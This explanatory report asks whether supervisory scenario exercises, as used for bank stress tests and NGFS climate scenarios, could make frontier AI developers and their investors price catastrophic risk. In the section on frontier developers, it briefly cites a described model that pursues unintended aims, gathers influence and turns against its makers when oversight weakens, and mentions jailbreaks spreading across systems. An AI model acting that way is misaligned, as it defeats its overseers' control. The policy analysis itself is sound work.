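# Could regulator-set scenario stress tests make AI developers and investors price catastrophic risk?

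## What is a supervisory scenario exercise, and why propose one for AI?

In a supervisory scenario exercise, a public authority that oversees financial firms, such as the Bank of England or the European Central Bank, describes a severe future event, and a group of firms estimate what it would cost them. The event might be a deep recession or a sudden carbon tax. The supervisor may tighten its rules for firms that would lose heavily. It may also publish the estimates, so that investors can reconsider what they pay for the firms' shares and bonds. Supervisors began using the method on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis, first for recessions and later for climate change.

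The proposal for AI would apply this method to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A regulator would write a scenario in which an AI system causes a catastrophe or helps someone cause one. The developers would estimate how much the catastrophe would cost them, and regulators and investors would see the estimates. The hope is that people will spend more to prevent a disaster once they have had to estimate its cost.

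This hope is better founded when a company neglects a risk because its managers misjudge it, since a scenario can correct their judgment. But managers may also judge a risk accurately and still neglect it because other people would bear most of the loss, and a scenario does not shift that loss onto the company.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked regulators for "AI stress tests" to prepare financial firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, as Insurance Journal reported in *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was already analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and was incorporating AI into its cyber and operational tests.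 This work concerns harm to banks and markets, whereas the proposal for AI developers concerns harm that their products could do to everyone else.

### Stress tests, exploratory exercises and disclosure

Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a primer from an organisation that trains financial supervisors, defines the supervisory stress test broadly. The supervisor designs the exercise, several institutions face the same shocks at the same time, and the results serve the supervisor's purposes. In a "bottom-up" test the firms calculate the results with their own models and data, and in a "top-down" test the supervisor uses its own. Because this definition covers exercises with quite different consequences, it helps to reserve "stress test" for those with a pass mark or an effect on capital.

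Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. A bank with 100 of loans and 8 of capital can lose 8 before its depositors or other lenders lose anything. Supervisors therefore set a minimum, called a capital requirement, which a stress test can raise. In the United States the requirement for a large bank starts at 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adds a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5%, which depends partly on how the bank did in the test, and a surcharge for banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a buffer of 2.5%, the minimum, for JPMorgan Chase and 11.5% for DB USA, the American arm of Deutsche Bank. Shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than deposits do, so a larger buffer gives managers a reason to cut back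 whatever lost most in the scenario.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 test shows how the method works and how its effect depends on what the supervisor does with the results. The scenario was a severe global recession in which unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the 32 banks would together have lost more than $708 billion, and their capital ratio would have fallen by 1.6 percentage points. All of them stayed above the minimum. But the Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep the buffers unchanged until 2027 while it revised its models in light of public comment, so the test had no effect on required capital that year.

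The British version leaves more to judgment. Every other year the Bank of England compares each large bank's capital in the scenario with a "hurdle rate", the level the bank should keep throughout. The Bank of England considers the result when it sets the bank's buffer, but doesn't set the buffer mechanically from it. A bank that falls below the hurdle may have to act to improve its capital position.

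An exploratory scenario exercise has no pass mark and no automatic consequence. The main example is the Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise, in which the largest British banks and insurers estimated their losses under three thirty-year scenarios. *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) describes it as an "exploratory exercise as opposed to a stress test". The Bank ruled out using the results to set capital requirements and did not intend to publish individual firms' results. These choices remove the first channel and weaken the channel through investors, who see only totals and ranges.

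The remaining channel is learning. To answer the supervisor's questions, a bank has to find out where its borrowers' buildings are and how its large corporate customers would cope with a high carbon price, and its board has to discuss the result. The Bank of England reports that its exploratory exercises exposed gaps in banks' data and models, and that the banks praised them. The praise is weak evidence, since a firm has little reason to complain about a test that cannot hurt it, but the data gaps were real findings. The Bank also names AI adoption as a possible subject for a future exploratory exercise.

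Disclosure means that a company publishes information about its own risks. This may include the results of a scenario, which the company often chooses itself. The intention is that investors who read that a company is exposed to some danger will pay less for its shares or ask for a higher interest rate, and that its managers will respond to the cost. Täger and Dikau (2023), in *Purposeful scenario analysis*, point out a difficulty in designing the scenarios. Investors can compare the answers if every company uses the same scenario, but it may miss what matters to a particular company. Letting each company write its own may give a better fit, but also lets it choose one that flatters it.

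Each of these channels depends on a different condition. The capital channel works only if the supervisor has legal power over the firm's funding. Learning works only if managers would act on bad news. Disclosure works only if readers expect to bear some of the loss, which is the hardest condition to meet for a catastrophe. Even for climate change, Täger and Dikau found in 2023 that scenario exercises had not yet led directly to significant changes in supervisors' requirements or in investment practice.

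### Tail risk and externality

A tail risk is a very large loss that people judge unlikely. Suppose an insurer has a 1 in 200 chance each year of having to pay out £1 billion after an extreme storm. On average this costs it £5 million a year, so it ought to charge its customers at least that much. But a manager who stays for twenty years has about a 90% chance of never seeing such a storm, and may come to treat the £5 million as profit. A scenario can help a great deal here because it makes the manager consider the storm before it happens, and the insurer has strong reason to care, since it would pay the £1 billion itself.

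An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on other people and that its owners do not pay. The usual example is a factory that empties its waste into a river and ruins a fishery downstream. The factory's owners may know exactly how much damage they do and still not pay for it. A more accurate estimate of the damage would not change their accounts, although it might help the fishermen in court or persuade a government to tax the waste.

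The worst AI risks are probably of both kinds. A developer might underestimate the chance of a catastrophe and also expect to pay for only a small share of the damage. Correcting the estimate would make the developer more careful, but only in proportion to the share it expected to pay for.

### The tragedy of the horizon

The argument for applying scenarios to climate change goes back largely to a speech Mark Carney gave in September 2015 at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Carney was then governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. Economists had long described pollution as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses what nobody owns. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, Carney (2015) argued that climate change was also a problem of time, because its worst effects would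 arrive beyond the period that the people in charge planned for. Monetary policy had a horizon of about two years, financial stability policy about a decade, and credit ratings typically only three years. He warned that by the time climate change became a pressing matter for financial stability, it might be too late to prevent it.

Carney did not put numbers on the investor's side of this, but a standard calculation shows the size of the effect. An investor who can earn 8% a year turns 10 today into about 100 in thirty years. The same investor will therefore treat a loss of 100 in thirty years as a loss of about 10 today:

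100 / (1.08)³⁰ = 100 / 10.06 ≈ 9.9

At a 3% rate, the same loss would count as about 41. A company that discounts at 8% may therefore foresee the loss exactly and still spend very little to avoid it.

Carney's description of the tragedy also includes a problem that discounting does not capture. He spoke of a cost imposed on future generations that the present one "has no direct incentive to fix". This is an externality whose victims live later than the polluter. Even an investor with a discount rate of zero would ignore it, because the loss falls on someone else. "Tragedy of the horizon" covers both the discounted loss and the loss to others, but the remedies in the speech deal mainly with the first.

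Those remedies were better disclosure by companies, some official guidance on the future price of carbon, and stress testing, which Carney compared to a time machine. In the same speech, the founding one for climate exercises, he rejected the strongest available channel, which was changing capital rules to speed up low-carbon finance. He argued that such rules exist to protect financial stability and that experience had shown the danger of using them for anything else.

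It also gave governments the task of making polluters pay. Carney wanted markets to reflect externalities, but he thought they would adjust early only if investors had information and believed in the policies governments announced. A forecast of a carbon tax can lower the price of a coal company today, but investors have much less to forecast if there is no tax or serious prospect of one. Carney also mentioned that victims might sue. Asbestos, a risk that had once looked small, was expected to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States alone.

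### Frontier AI developers and the harms people fear

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Few companies try to train such models because of the expense, so a regulator would have few firms to examine.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, from mass casualties to human extinction. The sustainable-development institute IISD, in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence, lists malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as job losses. Fears of catastrophe mostly concern malicious use and malfunctions. Somebody might use a model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or developers might lose control of a system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*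 (Mehta, 2026) describes a model that quietly pursues aims its makers did not intend, gathers influence, and turns against them when oversight weakens.

An AI system that runs important software or equipment could cause a large accident by making an error that spreads before anyone can step in, even if no criminal is using it and it hasn't turned against people. The risk grows as developers give their systems more freedom to act alone. People dispute how likely any of this is. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report expresses uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real danger from weapons, given the practical obstacles to making them.

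### How far the comparison with climate goes

Both subjects lack a record of the worst events, so nobody can estimate the losses by averaging past ones. Scenario analysis suits this situation because it needs a plausible course of events but not an agreed probability. In both cases, much of the damage would fall on outsiders, and a single firm sees only part of the danger. Mehta gives the example of a "jailbreak", a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, which works against one company's system and then against similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. A supervisor that gives every firm the same scenario at once is well placed to notice shared weaknesses.

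The comparison with climate exercises is doubtful because AI developers would be tested on a risk they help create. The banks and insurers in a climate exercise mostly don't cause the risk, but they lend to coal companies and insure houses on the coast, so they estimate losses that would be their own. An AI developer would be closer to the coal company. It could estimate its own losses from a catastrophe honestly and still leave out nearly all the harm, since a company's owners can lose no more than they put in.

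Climate scenarios also use a carbon price to turn harm to others into a cost for firms. In the Bank of England's early-action scenario, it rises from about $30 a tonne to nearly $900 by 2050. An AI scenario would need an equivalent, perhaps a large court award or an order to withdraw a model, and its designers would have to decide how severe to make it.

The time horizon may also differ. If an AI catastrophe could happen within five years, an investor who discounts at 8% would value a loss of 100 five years away at 68 today. Discounting would then explain little of the neglect, and the case for AI scenarios would have to rest on investors misjudging the risk or on the harm falling on others. There is also a practical problem, because AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, while the Bank of England's capital test alone takes eleven months.

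Mehta, who favours bank-style rules for AI, sees further limits. An auditor can check a bank's capital on its balance sheet, but nothing comparable exists for a model's capability. Mehta's "buffers" therefore consist of safety testing, independent audits and limits on deployment. A central bank can also lend to the financial system when a bank's capital proves too small, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a harmful AI system that has already spread. Mehta accepts that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance without the conditions that make them work there.

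## When have ordinary bank stress tests worked, and when have they failed?

American regulators first tied required capital to a stress test in 2002, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Six years later the government had to rescue both. In 2009 regulators tested the largest banks during a panic, and the panic eased. The basic calculation was similar in both cases, so the outcomes differed because of the scenarios, the models and what the government did with the results.

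### How a capital test works

The Federal Reserve first sets out quarterly paths for output, unemployment, interest rates, house prices and share prices over a little more than two years. Statistical models fitted to past data then estimate the losses banks would suffer under this scenario. For a mortgage, a model estimates how likely the borrower is to default as unemployment rises and the house loses value, and how much the bank would recover by selling the house. Other models estimate the interest and fees the bank would still earn. This income absorbs some of the losses, and the bank's capital absorbs the rest.

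Supervisors compare the remaining capital with the bank's assets, each weighted by the risk the rules assign to it. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the American weights as zero for government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. Suppose a small bank has invested 1,000 in the following assets, and shareholders provided 72 of that.

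| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Loss rate in scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 | 3% | 12 |
| Corporate loans | 400 | 100% | 400 | 8% | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | | 44 |

If the bank earns 20 during the recession and its weighted assets stay the same, its capital ratio changes as follows:

Before: 72 / 600 = 12%

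After: (72 + 20 − 44) / 600 = 48 / 600 = 8%

The stress capital buffer equals the fall in the ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. The fall here is 4 percentage points. If the bank plans dividends of 3.6, which is 0.6% of its weighted assets, its buffer is 4.6%. With the basic 4.5% requirement added, the bank needs 9.1%, or capital of 54.6. It has 72, so it passes comfortably. If its capital later dropped below 54.6, the rules would limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

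The bank's required capital depends heavily on the loss rates in the supervisor's model, which the bank may never have seen. If the model put losses on corporate loans at 4% instead of 8%, the ratio would fall by only 1.3 points, the minimum buffer would apply, and the bank would need capital of 42. That is 12.6 less than it needs at 8%, a difference of more than a sixth of what its shareholders have put in.

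### The American test of 2009

At the start of 2009 investors didn't know how much the banks would lose on mortgages, or what the government would do with a bank that ran short of capital. In February the Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The test became known as the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). The banks first estimated their losses, using ranges of loss rates that the supervisors gave them. For subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, the range was 21% to 28% over two years. The supervisors then reviewed the banks' estimates and produced their own.

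According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 banks tested would lose $599 billion in 2009 and 2010 if the recession was worse than expected. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks needed more common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that takes losses first. The shortfall was $185 billion at the end of 2008, but by May asset sales, swaps of other shares for common equity and good earnings had reduced it to $75 billion. The supervisors published each bank's figures and gave the ten until early November to make up the shortfall.

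Nine of the ten did so. The Dallas Fed (2009) reported that common equity at the ten had risen by more than $77 billion. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) gives a total of $100 billion, which includes money raised by several banks that had no shortfall.

The Treasury had promised to provide capital to qualifying banks that could not raise it privately. Only GMAC (later Ally Financial), the bank that missed the deadline, took the offer. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, nevertheless consider the promise critical to SCAP's credibility. Without it, announcing that ten banks were short of capital might have started a run on them, and the supervisors would have had a strong reason to find a smaller shortfall. Taxpayers also already had a large stake in the 19 banks through the Treasury's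 $216 billion of preferred shares.

Share prices give some evidence of what investors learned. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) describes how the banks' shares moved around four announcements. Shares in the banks that needed capital rose relative to the others twice. The first time was in late February, when the Treasury published the terms of its support and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said the results would not be the basis for nationalising banks. The second was in May, when the results were published. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse in banks whose shortfalls were larger relative to what investors had expected.

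Morgan concludes that the test calmed the panic by supplying information, but the February rise came more than two months before anyone saw the results. Some of the information that mattered was about how the government would treat a weak bank, which loss estimates could not have provided.

### Later American tests

The Federal Reserve made the tests annual from 2011. In the early years, if it objected to a bank's capital plan, the bank could pay only the dividends the Federal Reserve approved. Flannery and colleagues studied nine dates up to 2015 on which results came out. Earlier studies had averaged the movements in bank shares and found mixed effects. Averaging can hide a reaction, because a 3% rise in one bank's shares on good news cancels out a 3% fall in another's on bad news. Flannery and colleagues instead measured the size of each movement regardless of direction. They found that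 prices moved unusually far on most of the dates and that trading increased. The effect was stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt.

Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) compared how different kinds of asset reacted to the results and found that investors valued the information about banks' resilience, not only the news about dividends. However, most of this evidence comes from good years for banks, when few failed the test.

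The tests also seem to have changed lending. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, found that tested banks reduced the supply of credit, particularly to riskier borrowers. Flannery and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of loans, but they had only totals for each type of lending. The two findings are compatible, because a bank that dropped its riskiest corporate customers while keeping its total corporate lending constant would look unchanged in those data. The reduction makes banks safer, but many of the borrowers who lose credit would have repaid.

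### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law had created a supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to make them hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the stress test. Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded in 2002, in a series published by Fannie Mae, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in each of the 24 quarters the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

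Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found that OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In older data, a borrower with a deposit of less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one with a deposit of more than 40%. By the end of 2008, that borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Even when given the actual future house prices, the original model predicted that only about 0.5% of the loans would default over two years. The actual rate reached 2.5% in 2008. Refitting the same model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006.

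The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO used house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which fell by 11% from their peak. American house prices fell by almost 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues put little blame on OFHEO for missing the depth of the fall, which had no precedent in the national data. They also accept that a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it saved. Their stronger criticism is that prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a mortgage, so the rise protected new loans when they were most vulnerable.

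The test would have shown a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue, if it had used an updated model, more data such as local unemployment, and the house prices that actually followed. Even this version counted only the loans the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run before then would have missed them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 against including future loans, rightly saying that any assumption about them would be speculative, but leaving them out amounted to assuming that the companies would make no more bad loans.

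### Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union's banking regulator, tested 90 banks in the first half of 2011. In the test scenario, output fell 4 percentage points below the baseline, and a bank passed if its core capital stayed above 5% of its risk-weighted assets (EBA, 2011). Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that had specialised in lending to local governments, reported core capital of €17.0 billion against risk-weighted assets of €140.8 billion, a ratio of 12.1% (Dexia, 2011). The ratio fell only to 10.4% in the scenario, and Dexia ranked 12th of the 90 banks, according to De Groen's *A closer look at Dexia*. Less than 12 weeks after the results, Dexia was close to collapse. Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the Belgian part of the group, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*.

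The main fault was how the EBA treated government debt. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had all needed rescue loans by then, but the scenario included no default by a euro-area government. Banks had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but only had to set aside larger provisions for those they intended to keep. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, later admitted that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of its treatment of government debt, as City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported.

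The European Commission defended the stress tests by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This defence is weak because investors wanted to see the banks tested against exactly that kind of worsening.

De Groen calls Dexia's capital ratios misleading. As the example above shows, a ratio can mislead when a bank holds government bonds, because they carry a risk weight of zero and the bank can buy more of them without lowering its ratio. The EBA also tested only capital, not access to cash. Dexia relied on short-term loans, and a bank can fail when its lenders stop renewing such loans, even if its capital ratio looks healthy.

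Only eight banks, all relatively small, failed the European test, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011). In SCAP, more than half of the banks had needed capital. Part of the reason may be that several European governments' own ability to repay was in doubt, so they could not have promised banks capital as the Treasury did. A supervisor in that position has little reason to reveal a capital shortfall that nobody can cover.

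### Should supervisors publish their models?

The best argument for keeping a stress test's model secret comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The 1992 law required their regulator, OFHEO, to make the test public in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and OFHEO published every equation. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be a "black box". Frame and colleagues argue that the test became a compliance exercise, because the companies could calculate the capital cost of a loan in advance and take risks that the model captured badly. OFHEO also had to consult the public before making any important change, which helps explain why the model stayed the same for so long.

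In the worked example, a bank that knew the model assumed 4% losses on loans that would really lose 8% would have good reason to buy more of them. If other banks did the same, they would all be exposed to the same mistake.

Banks object to secrecy mainly on due process grounds. A stress test restricts what a bank can pay its shareholders, and American agencies must normally publish a rule and invite comments before they enforce it. A bank can't challenge an error in a model it can't see, or plan for a capital buffer that changes unpredictably each year. Industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results.

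The Federal Reserve had said that month that it would revise the test, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and take comments on them. It adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and important changes to the models. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two tests. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in required capital without much effect on the total.

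Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets. Appel would stop using the test to set capital and instead use it more flexibly to find weaknesses and make banks correct them.

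The reforms meet a reasonable legal objection, but they bring back part of the procedure that slowed OFHEO down. The Levy Economics Institute gives an example of what a supervisor may need to correct. The projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because high interest rates raised projected income. Those rates also reduce the value of bonds banks already own, but capital ratios only partly reflect this loss. The scenario also assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, so it leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. Averaging would delay the effect of any correction. If a bank's projected fall rose from 2 points to 4, its buffer would at first reflect a fall of 3.

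### Conditions for a useful test

A supervisor needs exposures that it can measure and data on past losses that resemble the losses to come. In 2009 the banks could list their mortgages by type of borrower, region and year, and supervisors could apply a loss rate to each group. OFHEO had nearly twenty years of mortgage records, but lending changed and the records became a poor guide to losses within a few years. Climate exercises have had much less data, and a test of AI developers would have even less.

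The result must also have a consequence that the firm cannot ignore. SCAP gave ten banks six months to raise capital. Nine did, and the Treasury supplied what the tenth still lacked. OFHEO's test also had legal force, but it required so little capital that neither company had to change anything. A binding rule therefore helps only if the estimate behind it is roughly right.

Finally, a stress test needs somebody who can deal with a bad result. The Treasury's offer in 2009 let supervisors report large shortfalls without causing the failures they feared. It worked partly because the terms were public and banks had to seek private money first where they could. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had vaguer support, since investors assumed the government would stand behind their debts. Frame and colleagues argue that this assumption reduced the companies' incentive to invest in risk management.

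These conditions help little if the firms can intimidate their supervisor. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year, and the two companies it supervised, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. When OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in OFHEO's initial 2005 budget withheld money until the agency replaced its director.

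## How did supervisors build climate scenarios that run for decades?

Supervisors had to borrow most of the material for their decades-long climate scenarios from climate scientists and energy modellers, because no bank has records from a world 3°C warmer than before the industrial age to fit a model to, as it has for mortgage defaults. They did this through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which central banks and supervisors set up in 2017. The group was meant to support the goals of the Paris climate agreement, partly by helping the financial system manage climate risk and partly by directing money towards low-carbon investment, according to ESG Today's *NGFS Releases its First Short Term Climate Scenarios*. It had grown to 150 central banks by September 2026, according to De Meulemeester's *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity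 threats* (2026).

### Why central banks wanted a shared set

Central banks already had models for forecasting the economy. According to NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025), these models usually contain little about energy or farming and often forecast no further ahead than the next boom or recession.

The Dutch central bank worked within those limits in 2018, when it wrote four scenarios, each lasting five years. In the first, governments suddenly raise the price of carbon by $100 a tonne. In the second, a breakthrough in energy storage lets the share of renewable energy double. The third combines the two shocks. In the fourth, neither shock happens, and consumers and investors lose confidence. The bank did not tie any of these scenarios to a temperature, so it needed no climate model. But over several decades the amount of warming depends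 on the policies governments adopt, and a scenario that omits this link becomes less useful the longer it runs.

A shared set of scenarios also saves work and makes results comparable. Few supervisors could build their own model of the world's energy system, and without shared scenarios, a bank that operates in ten countries would have to answer ten sets of questions. The NGFS published its first scenarios in 2020 and put the data online for anyone to use.

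### The four families

The scenarios combine two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the chance of losses from the move away from fossil fuels, such as a coal plant that has to close early. Physical risk is the chance of losses from the changing climate itself, such as a flooded factory. Governments can reduce physical risk by accepting some transition risk, and the four families of scenarios differ in how well governments do this. The table shows the seven scenarios in the fifth edition, with NGFS's median estimates of warming at the end of the century.

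| Family | Scenario | What governments do | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Low Demand | Adopt strict policies at once, while people use much less energy | 1.1°C |
| Orderly | Net Zero 2050 | Adopt strict policies at once and end net carbon dioxide emissions around 2050 | 1.4°C |
| Orderly | Below 2°C | Tighten policies gradually | 1.8°C |
| Disorderly | Delayed Transition | Keep existing policies until 2030, then tighten them sharply | 1.7°C |
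| Hot house world | Nationally Determined Contributions | Carry out the pledges they have made for 2030 | 2.3°C |
| Hot house world | Current Policies | Keep only the policies already in force | 3.0°C |
| Too little, too late | Fragmented World | Keep existing policies until 2030, after which only some countries tighten them | 2.4°C |

Scenarios from different families can end with similar warming. Delayed Transition and Below 2°C end with almost the same warming, but companies in Delayed Transition have to cut emissions much faster after 2030, so more of them are left with equipment they can no longer use profitably. Fragmented World ends slightly hotter than the scenario in which governments merely keep their pledges, even though some countries go through a costly late transition.

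The labels have also become less accurate with time. *NGFS long-term scenarios, narratives and key findings* (Hayez, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2025) describes Net Zero 2050 as only "as orderly as still possible". Emissions stayed high after the first edition, so each new edition had to fit steeper cuts into the years left before 2050. Even with these cuts, warming in the scenario exceeds 1.5°C by up to 0.2°C around mid-century before falling back.

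The NGFS doesn't attach probabilities to the scenarios or present them as forecasts. A bank can use them to estimate what it would lose in a hot house world, but must decide for itself how much weight to give that estimate.

### From a story about policy to a carbon price

The modellers start every scenario from the same standard projection, in which social and economic trends continue much as before. World population reaches 9.5 billion in 2050 and 9.8 billion in 2100, while annual output, adjusted for inflation, grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $641 trillion in 2100 (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025, *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*). Using a common background makes the effects of climate policy easier to see. It also means no scenario starts from a world that has become much poorer or less cooperative for other reasons.

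The modellers then add climate policies. For the fifth edition, they included laws and official targets up to March 2024. In the Fragmented World scenario, for example, countries with a net zero target get 80% of the way to it, and the rest keep their current policies.

These assumptions go into three integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. Each model calculates which power stations, fuels and crops would meet the world's needs within a given limit on emissions. The NGFS uses three because they rest on different assumptions. REMIND-MAgPIE finds the path that maximizes people's welfare over the whole century, and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM finds the cheapest energy system over the same period. Both assume that investors know the future, while in GCAM investors see only a short way ahead.

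A scenario about a shock doesn't work if investors have perfect foresight, because they would prepare for it. For the Delayed Transition scenario, the modellers therefore solve the years before 2030 separately, so that nobody in the model expects the strict policies that follow.

The models also use different prices. A new coal power station in 2025 costs about $2,950 per kilowatt in GCAM and $567 in the cheapest region of MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM. Running all three models gives some idea of how much the results depend on such choices, but would not reveal errors they share.

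One of the main results is a carbon price. Suppose a country has to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes. It can cut 60 million by closing coal plants, at $40 a tonne, and the other 40 million by capturing carbon at cement works, at $150 a tonne. The model's carbon price is then $150, the cost per tonne of the most expensive cut the country needs. Economists call this a shadow price. It would be $150 even if the government planned to ban old cement kilns instead of taxing emissions, so it measures how strict the policy is. Ju and colleagues warn users not to read it as a forecast of market prices.

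The integrated assessment models output energy use, fuel prices, emissions and carbon prices. A climate model called MAGICC converts the emissions into a path for global temperature. The energy and carbon figures are used in estimating how each country's economy changes.

### From the energy system to the economy

The integrated assessment models divide the world into between 12 and 32 regions, which is too coarse for a national supervisor. A program called DSCALE splits the regional results among countries. It starts from each country's current energy use and moves it slowly towards the regional path. The two meet in 2100 in the Net Zero 2050 scenario but not until 2200 in the Delayed Transition scenario, so a country's current energy use affects the Delayed Transition results for longer. DSCALE outputs each country's energy use, carbon price and the revenue that a carbon tax would raise.

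These figures go into NiGEM, a model of the world economy from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London. When firms have less usable energy for each unit of output, productivity falls. Changes in world energy prices have a larger effect, through imports, on countries that rely on fossil fuels, and countries that export fossil fuels lose sales. NiGEM then calculates output, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and share prices. A bank can put these results into its own models, much as it would use the Federal Reserve's recession scenario.

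Some of the difference between the families comes from assumptions made at this stage. In the orderly scenarios, governments put half of the carbon revenue into public investment and use the other half to repay debt. In the others, they use all of it to cut taxes. NGFS lists this choice among the main influences on economic growth in the scenarios. The modellers also assume a loss of business confidence in Delayed Transition and Fragmented World, which they represent by raising the return investors demand by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032. The scenarios therefore partly assume that an orderly transition is better for growth, though that may well be true.

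The results also flow only from the integrated assessment models to NiGEM. If NiGEM projects a recession, energy demand in the integrated assessment models does not fall in response.

### How a damage function works

So far the chain has covered only the cost of cutting emissions. The cost of warming enters mainly through a damage function, an equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. A simple version is:

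D = a × T²

D is the percentage of output lost, T is warming in degrees, and a is a number that researchers estimate. If a is 1, which makes the arithmetic easy, the losses are:

At 1.5°C: 1 × 1.5² = 2.25%

At 3°C: 1 × 3² = 9%

Twice the warming causes four times the loss. With world output of $641 trillion in 2100, the loss would be about $14 trillion a year at 1.5°C and $58 trillion at 3°C. The result depends heavily on the exponent. If the function cubed the warming instead of squaring it, and still gave a 2.25% loss at 1.5°C, the loss at 3°C would be 18% rather than 9%.

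Early economic models of climate change set such numbers largely by expert judgment. The NGFS instead uses functions estimated from historical data. Researchers compare economic growth in hotter and cooler years, or wetter and drier ones, across many places, and apply the relationship to future temperatures. This method can capture effects that nobody thought to list, but it misses any that have not happened yet.

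It also leaves open how long the damage lasts. If a hot year cuts output by 1% and the economy then recovers, the damage is small. But if warming takes 0.1 percentage points off growth every year, output after 75 years is about 7% lower than it would have been. Ju and colleagues say the persistence of such effects is unresolved and strongly affects the size of the estimates.

The first edition, in 2020, used three damage functions and showed the range between them. From the second edition on, the NGFS used only one, which the economists Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz had published in 2020. They estimated that about 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century would reduce world output in 2100 by 7% to 14%.

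NGFS (2024) changed the function again in Phase V, the fifth edition, released in November 2024. The new function came from a study by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues that used other weather measures as well as average temperature. They estimated that incomes would be 19% lower by around 2050 than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions until then. That loss was larger than the top of the earlier range and came half a century sooner. Kotz and colleagues later retracted the study. The new function did not affect Phase V's estimates of transition risk, because the models calculate those separately.

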